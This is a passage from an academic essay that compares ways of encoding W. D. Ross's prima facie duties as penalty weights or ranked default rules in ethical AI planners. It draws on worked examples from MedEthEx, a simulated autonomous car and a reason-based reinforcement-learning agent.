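The third check shows a limit to the argument for a separate constraint. A slightly higher tolerance changes the car's behaviour only slightly, but a small change in the relative penalties can still change it abruptly. Svegliato and colleagues don't publish their penalties, but their car on Gray Street always drove at the limit in heavy traffic and only sometimes sped in light traffic. If Gray Street is a city street, this suggests that the ratio of the two penalties was below 7/3. That threshold depends only on the speeds, so nobody chose it for a moral reason.

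The model's probabilities need testing, as the penalties do. Nashed and colleagues describe testing a policy under several transition functions in case the original one is wrong. In the example, if heavy traffic were twice as common, policy A would still meet the tolerance, but policy B would incur twice the permitted penalty.

For the fourth check, evaluators could follow the Ethical Turing Test for GenEth and ask ethicists who did not work on the system. They could also show the ethicists complete trips instead of probabilities because, as Nashed and colleagues note, people have poor intuitions about probability. An ethicist might find five violations on one trip unacceptable without having any opinion about an expected penalty of 1.

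Expert time is scarce, so the choice of cases matters. In *SEED-SET*, Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a program to choose them. It learns how a scenario affects measurable outcomes, such as fire damage or cost, and which outcomes a stakeholder prefers, based on pairwise comparisons. It then picks new scenarios that should be informative and relevant to those preferences. In tests that included power supply and firefighting drones, it generated up to twice as many of the best test cases as other methods.

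However, a language model, GPT-4o, made the comparisons in these tests by following a written description of what the stakeholder wanted. This is an inexpensive way to check a planner against a standard that someone has already put into words, but it can't show that the standard itself is wrong. People who are free to reject an ethical planner's list of duties should therefore make at least some of the judgments about it.

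## Whether fixed weights can follow context

The designer chose the simulated car's penalties before the trip began. Ross held that the weight of a duty depends on the circumstances. A designer who follows Ross therefore needs to know whether penalties set in advance can change with the circumstances in the right way.

### Ross on comparative stringency

Ross writes that he can see no general rules for comparing the stringency of prima facie duties. He adds only that the duties of "perfect obligation", which are keeping promises, repairing wrongs and returning services, have a great deal of stringency. For the rest, he quotes Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception, which Ross calls highly fallible but the only guide we have.

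A designer could treat these remarks as starting weights, with high numbers for fidelity, reparation and gratitude. But one number per duty is not enough, because the force of a duty can vary from case to case. Ross says that keeping a promise normally comes before helping someone, but that helping becomes the duty when it would do very great good and the promise is comparatively trivial.

Ross considers the objection that his theory gives no principle for finding out what one ought to do, and replies that his rivals are no better off. A follower of Moore who must choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure has only an opinion about which is the greater good. This is a fair reply to Moore, but it doesn't help a designer who has to give each duty a numerical penalty weight.

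He also makes the stronger claim that even someone who knew exactly how far an act would benefit their benefactors and harm other people could not deduce from any principle whether it was right on the whole. A penalty function is still compatible with this claim, because Ross's definition of the right act presupposes that prima facie rightness and wrongness are comparable in each case, and the function could record the results of those comparisons. But Ross denies that anyone has a formula for working out the results beforehand.

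On Ross's view, keeping a promise always counts in an act's favour, whatever else is true of the act, just as an isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever its area. Only the weight it carries varies. The penalty function in Svegliato and colleagues fits this part of Ross's view well. Its values are always positive, so neglecting a duty can never improve a policy's moral score.

### How circumstances change a duty's force

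Circumstances can affect a duty in several ways, and they make different demands on the penalties.

| What changes | Example for a hospital robot | What the penalty has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Amount at stake | It is late with insulin, not with a newspaper | grow with the amount |
| A strengthening or weakening feature | A patient calls for help and nobody else is near | rise or fall by some factor |
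| A cancelling feature | The nurse says she no longer needs the delivery | drop to zero |
| Combination | It brings lunch with neither knife nor fork | differ from the sum of two penalties |
| History | It has already let the same nurse down today | depend on earlier events |

Fixed weights can handle some changes in context. If the state records the amount at stake, the planner can multiply that amount by a constant weight. The designer can also define neglect so that a late delivery doesn't count if the nurse has released the robot from its promise.

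Ross often explains a change in the verdict by finding another duty, without changing the weight of the first. Suppose one act would produce 1,000 units of good for a very good man and another would produce 1,001 for a very bad one. Ross thinks it is not self-evidently right to choose the larger amount, because the duty of justice opposes it. He also says people have a stronger obligation to correct an unjust distribution if they have taken part in the system that caused it, because reparation then reinforces justice. A planner with fixed weights can represent both cases by adding the penalty for a second duty.

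Fixed weights are harder to apply to combinations of omissions. *The Significance of Value Additivity* points out that a knife and fork together may be very useful although either alone is of limited use. Once a robot has forgotten the fork for lunch, forgetting the knife as well does little further harm. If each omission has a penalty of 2, the planner assigns a total of 4 for both, although 2.5 might be more accurate. The designer can correct this by lowering one penalty in states where the robot has forgotten both.

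Over time the error can go the other way. Missing a patient's lunch and then her dinner is probably more than twice as bad as missing one meal. The planner adds up penalties from different steps, so the second one can be higher only if the state records that the robot missed the first meal. (The same is true of history in general, at the cost in extra states described earlier.)

### The additive fallacy and holism about reasons

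Philosophers have argued about the same problem. In *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, Kagan (1992) describes someone who can save a drowning person only by stealing a boat. The theft counts against the rescue, and if the drowning person is the rescuer's wife, that may count further in favour of it. Whether the rescue is right depends on all these factors, but adding them up is only one way to combine them.

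In his 1988 article *The additive fallacy*, Kagan had already attacked the assumption that the function must be addition. He criticized a common style of argument that compares two cases differing in a single factor. In James Rachels's example, one man drowns a child for an inheritance and another, with the same motive, watches a child drown. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, but this follows only if the factor makes the same difference in every case.

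Self-defence shows how fixed weights can fail to follow context. Pushing an innocent person into a pit is much worse than failing to warn them about it. If the person is a murderous attacker, the two seem equally justified. Suppose an additive theory scores pushing at −100, failing to warn at −40 and self-defence at +100. Pushing the attacker then scores 0 and failing to warn him scores 60, so the theory still ranks pushing as worse. A theory in which self-defence multiplies the other scores by zero correctly gives both acts the same score.

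Jonathan Dancy holds that a feature can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another, a view called holism about reasons. Borrowing a book normally gives the borrower a reason to return it to the lender. But if the lender turns out to have stolen it from a library, Dancy thinks the borrower has no reason to return it to him, not merely a weak reason that the library's claim outweighs. Ross could answer that the duty arises only when the lender is entitled to lend the book, so it never arose in this case.

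Dancy uses holism to support particularism, the view that morality has no true and exceptionless principles. Berker (2007) explains in *Particular Reasons* that particularists deny that anyone can state in finite terms when a feature provides a reason, or how the reasons in a case combine. If they are right, no finite set of rules can generate correct penalties for every situation a machine might face.

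Holism doesn't lead directly to particularism, because general rules can produce context-dependent reasons. Mark Schroeder argues that some features that seem to have stopped being reasons are still reasons, but something else in the situation has reduced their weight so much that mentioning them would mislead people. The difference hardly matters for a planner, since a penalty of 0.001 and a penalty of zero will nearly always give the same policy.

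John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) instead models reasons as default rules, which hold unless something interferes, and lets some rules switch off others or change their priority. One rule could make borrowing a book a reason to return it to the lender, and another could exclude the first whenever the book is stolen. The borrower then has no such reason in the case Dancy describes, although neither rule has changed.

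Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, keeps the image of weighing reasons on a scale but lets context determine how heavy each one is. His later book manuscript, *The Weight of Reasons*, distinguishes weighting, which sets how much each consideration matters, from weighing, which determines how the considerations interact to give a verdict. In the planner, the penalty function does the weighting, and the tolerance limit on the summed penalties does the weighing. Context can therefore enter through the penalties without changing the rest of the linear program.

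### Three encodings of the MedEthEx verdicts

MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers when a patient refuses treatment, provides a convenient test with its 18 verdicts. Accepting the refusal can neglect non-maleficence and beneficence, while trying again to change the patient's mind neglects respect for autonomy. An encoding passes if the correct action has the lower total penalty in every case.

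The crudest encoding gives each duty a single penalty for neglect, however serious the neglect is. It gets at most 11 verdicts right, which is no better than always accepting the refusal. It can't distinguish severe harm from slight harm, or a fully autonomous refusal from one that rests on a false rumour.

A better version multiplies each duty's fixed weight by the scores that Anderson and colleagues gave the two actions. The earlier proof showed that no such weights fit all four training cases. Weights of 3 for autonomy and 2 for each other duty get 14 of the 18 verdicts right, and no other positive weights do better.

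Now let the penalties vary with the state. For accepting a refusal, the planner charges 0, 3 or 6 when the harm at stake is none, some or severe, and 0, 1 or 3 when the lost benefit is none, some or significant. The totals are:

| Harm at stake | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Significant benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Some | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Severe | 6 | 7 | 9 |

This encoding sets the penalty for trying again at 10 if the refusal is fully autonomous and 2 if it is not. Every total in the table is below 10, so accepting a fully autonomous refusal always has the lower penalty, and all nine of those verdicts are correct. When the refusal is not fully autonomous, accepting has the lower penalty only in the two cases where the total is 0 or 1, which are also the two in which the ethicists would accept it. In the other seven, the total is at least 3, so the health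 worker should try again, as the ethicists say. The encoding therefore gives the correct verdict in all 18 cases.

The margins are small. The patient whose religion forbids antibiotics could lose his life and a significant benefit, so accepting his refusal carries a penalty of 9, while challenging it carries a penalty of 10. Raising the penalty for severe harm from 6 to 8 would reverse that verdict. A much larger penalty for challenging a fully autonomous refusal would be safer on these cases, and any number above 9 is consistent with the verdicts. We therefore can't tell from them whether one such challenge is as bad as five challenges to other refusals or five hundred, which matters when a planner adds up penalties over a whole day.

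### Why a perfect fit can be empty

A score of 18 out of 18 is very weak support for state-dependent penalties if the penalty function φ may be any function of duty and state, because such a function can match any total penalties chosen for the states. In each state where the desired total is positive, the designer can list one duty as neglected and assign the whole penalty to it, listing no neglected duties where the total is zero.

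Eighteen cases with two possible verdicts each allow 2¹⁸ = 262,144 sets of verdicts. As long as accepting and trying again lead to different states, an unrestricted φ can reproduce any of these sets, including the exact opposite of the ethicists' verdicts or a set based on patients' surnames, if the state records them. Matching the ethicists is therefore no evidence that the penalties capture how duties work.

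The penalty function φ need not follow Ross's theory. Suppose the designer calls the only duty "fidelity" and sets its penalty at 2,000 minus the units of good produced. Keeping Ross's promise then has a penalty of 1,000, breaking it for one extra unit of good has a penalty of 999, and the planner breaks the promise. This function implements Moore's theory under the name "fidelity". Whether the planner follows Ross or Moore depends entirely on how the designer defines φ, not on the mathematical form of duties, penalties and a tolerance.

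An unrestricted table also gives no guidance on new states. None of the 18 verdicts involves danger to other people, so they are compatible with any penalty for a state in which the patient's infection could spread. The designer could ask ethicists about the new case and record their answer, but then the ethicists, not the planner, would have done the moral reasoning.

Berker similarly argues that if nobody can state when features give rise to reasons, or how those reasons combine, particularists no longer have a coherent notion of a reason for action. Likewise, if the number attached to a promise in one state is unrelated to the number attached to it in another, there is little point in calling both the weight of fidelity.

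### Rules that hold across states

The designer can restore some content by making the penalties follow rules that apply in every state. MedEthEx needs only one such rule. The fixed weights are 4 for each degree of harm, 2 for each degree of lost benefit and 3 for challenging a refusal. The rule multiplies the weight for challenging a refusal by five if the patient's decision is fully autonomous. Accepting a refusal then has a penalty between 0 and 12, and challenging one has a penalty of 3 or 15. With these four numbers, all 18 verdicts are correct.

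Rules of this kind could easily have failed. Suppose the designer requires two things:

- The penalty for accepting a refusal depends only on harm and benefit, and never falls as either rises.
- The penalty for trying again depends only on autonomy, and is no lower when the refusal is fully autonomous.

Penalties that obey these requirements can produce at most 175 of the 262,144 possible sets of verdicts, or about one in 1,500. They also extend to cases that nobody has judged. The four training verdicts settle 16 of the 18 cases under these requirements, whereas with an unrestricted table they settle only the four themselves. (The other two are the cases that involve harm but no other loss of benefit, where the refusal is not fully autonomous.)

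This success is less impressive than it looks from the numbers, since any reasonable ethicist would agree that greater harm is a stronger reason to try again. The factor of five is a more interesting claim because it applies outside the original dilemma. For example, a robot might have to check a drip to prevent some harm, with a penalty of 4 for leaving it unchecked, while the patient is telling it to stay out of the room. Under the rule, the penalty for entering is 3 if medication has confused the patient and 15 if she is thinking clearly, so the robot should enter in the first case and stay out in the second. If ethicists disagreed, the designer would learn that the rule is wrong or incomplete.

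Learned thresholds also restore content, because each MedEthEx clause covers many untested cases and later verdicts can contradict it. The clauses did fail outside the original dilemma, whereas an unrestricted table would have given no answer there and so could not have been wrong. Shared rules still suit a planner better than thresholds, because they supply penalties that it can add up and thresholds don't.

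How much freedom to allow is also a practical question. METHAD, the clinical program with learned connection weights, did noticeably worse on new cases than on its training cases. A designer who keeps adding exceptions should expect a similar gap and test the rules on cases that were not used to set them.

Ross would probably doubt that any such rule is exactly right, since he saw no general rules for comparing the stringency of duties. But his remark about duties of perfect obligation is a rough generalisation, so he evidently thought some patterns hold often enough to be worth stating. A designer can treat the factor of five as a similar generalisation and revise it when it gives the wrong result. If nearly every new case needs its own exception, however, the rules have become an unrestricted table again, and Ross's doubt was justified.

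### What penalties on states still miss

No penalty function can respond to a fact that the state leaves out. Suppose the MedEthEx state records harm and benefit but not whether the refusal is fully autonomous. The 18 cases then form nine pairs with identical states, and in seven of those pairs the two cases require opposite verdicts. Even an unrestricted φ can get only 11 of the 18 right. Fixed weights got 14 right when the state included autonomy, so leaving out one important fact causes more errors here than using a crude formula.

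Neglect of a duty can also depend on what else the machine could have done. MedEthEx scores beneficence by comparing each action with the only alternative. If the hospital acquires a gentler treatment that the patient would accept, each action has two alternatives, and the designer has to decide which one to compare it with.

The earlier remedy of penalising the action instead of the resulting state works for immediate alternatives, because the state determines which actions are available. It is less reliable when the alternative takes several steps. For example, whether a robot neglects a patient by waiting for a lift depends on whether it could have reached her by another route. If the hospital opens a new corridor, some old penalties become wrong even though nobody's moral views have changed. The designer would have to recalculate them from the new map, which is possible only with a rule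 for how they depend on the alternatives.

Tucker raises a different difficulty for any scheme with one number per reason, because he argues that reasons have two kinds of weight. Justifying weight is how good a reason is at making an act permissible, and requiring weight is how good it is at making the act required. Suppose someone could spend money on a pleasant dinner or do more good by giving it to an effective charity. Tucker thinks both are permissible, because the pleasure of the dinner justifies eating out without requiring it.

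A planner that always minimises penalties can permit both the dinner and the donation only if their penalties are exactly equal. If the charity then becomes slightly more effective, the planner must choose the donation, although dinner still seems permissible. Ross's theory has the same problem, because even the smallest advantage determines which act is right. A designer who agrees with Tucker would therefore have to depart from Ross as well as from the planner. Allowing some slack above the lowest penalty would permit both acts, but it would also permit small violations that nothing justifies.

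### Agents that rank reasons

Some researchers avoid weights altogether. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) object that moral rewards presuppose that an action's moral quality can be quantified, and that an agent trained on such rewards can't explicitly justify its actions. Their proposed agent uses Horty's default rules, which link morally relevant facts to obligations, such as "if a person is drowning, rescue them". Some rules have priority over others.

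At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It finds the rules that apply to the facts of the current state.
2. It checks whether any next action is compatible with all the resulting obligations.
3. If none is, it lets the higher-priority rules defeat the ones they conflict with. If the ranking doesn't settle the conflict, it picks one consistent set of obligations at random.
4. It removes the actions that don't conform and chooses among the rest according to its ordinary task, such as delivering a package.

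An obligation corresponds to a set of action sequences, so the agent can begin a rescue by stepping towards the water, even though that step alone saves nobody.

The agent learns its rules from a moral judge, who may be a human or a program. In the bridge conflict described earlier, the agent can reach a drowning person only by pushing someone else into the water. An agent that has not learned a ranking may choose at random to wait. The judge then tells it that it should have rescued the drowning person, and gives the drowning as the reason. The agent adds a rule linking that reason to rescue, if it doesn't already have one, and ranks it above every rule it followed when it waited.

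This kind of feedback contains more than the verdicts in MedEthEx, because the judge names the reason as well as the correct action. People criticise each other in this way all the time, which makes the method easy to use. Ranked rules can also produce the 18 medical verdicts without any numbers:

- A refusal is a reason to accept it.
- Harm at stake is a reason to try again, and outranks the mere refusal.
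- A significant benefit at stake is a reason to try again, and also outranks the mere refusal.
- A fully autonomous refusal is a reason to accept it, and outranks harm and benefit.

The charge of emptiness applies to rules too. If the designer gives every case its own label, one rule per label can reproduce any set of verdicts. These four rules have content because each applies to many cases.

Their ranking is as rigid as a fixed weight, however. Baum and colleagues use the version of Horty's theory in which priorities are fixed, not the one in which other rules can set them. Suppose the judge first ranks rescue above waiting, but later wants the agent to wait because the person in the water is a strong swimmer and the person on the bridge is a small child. If the judge cites the same facts as before, the agent ranks each rule above the other, which the logic doesn't allow. Baum and colleagues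 leave inconsistent feedback to future work. The judge could avoid the contradiction by citing the child, which would give the agent a new, more specific rule.

Ross would question the example ranking because it puts beneficence above non-maleficence. Pushing someone into dangerous water to reach another person is close to killing one to save the other, unless the agent can pull both out. Baum and colleagues offer the ranking as an illustration, and a judge who agreed with Ross could teach the opposite ranking.

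In 2025, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* presented the first working version of such an agent. In a simulated world with a bridge, the agent learned rules from a programmed judge and followed them while delivering packages. One module stopped it from pushing people off the bridge, and another trained it to rescue people. The thesis also discusses two limitations. An agent can learn priorities that fit one situation too closely, and the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities.

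A planner with penalties handles probability better than an agent that ranks its duties. Suppose the person in the water has a 1% chance of drowning without help, and crossing the bridge to reach them would certainly push someone else in, who would then have a 20% chance of drowning. An agent that ranks rescue first would cross, because its rule depends only on whether someone is in danger. With a penalty of 100 for each death, a planner would wait, because the expected penalty is 1 for waiting and at least 20 for crossing.

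Ranked rules also give no direct way to weigh several weaker reasons together against one stronger reason. In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2014) call this question accrual and treat it separately from priorities. A planner adds the penalties automatically, but the knife and fork example shows that simple addition can also be wrong.

The two methods could work together. Default rules could determine which duties apply in a state and which features strengthen or cancel them, and the planner could then use the resulting penalties to account for amounts and probabilities. A moral judge could correct the rules by giving reasons, as in the bridge example. Someone would still have to set the size of each penalty, because knowing that one reason outranks another doesn't tell you by how much.
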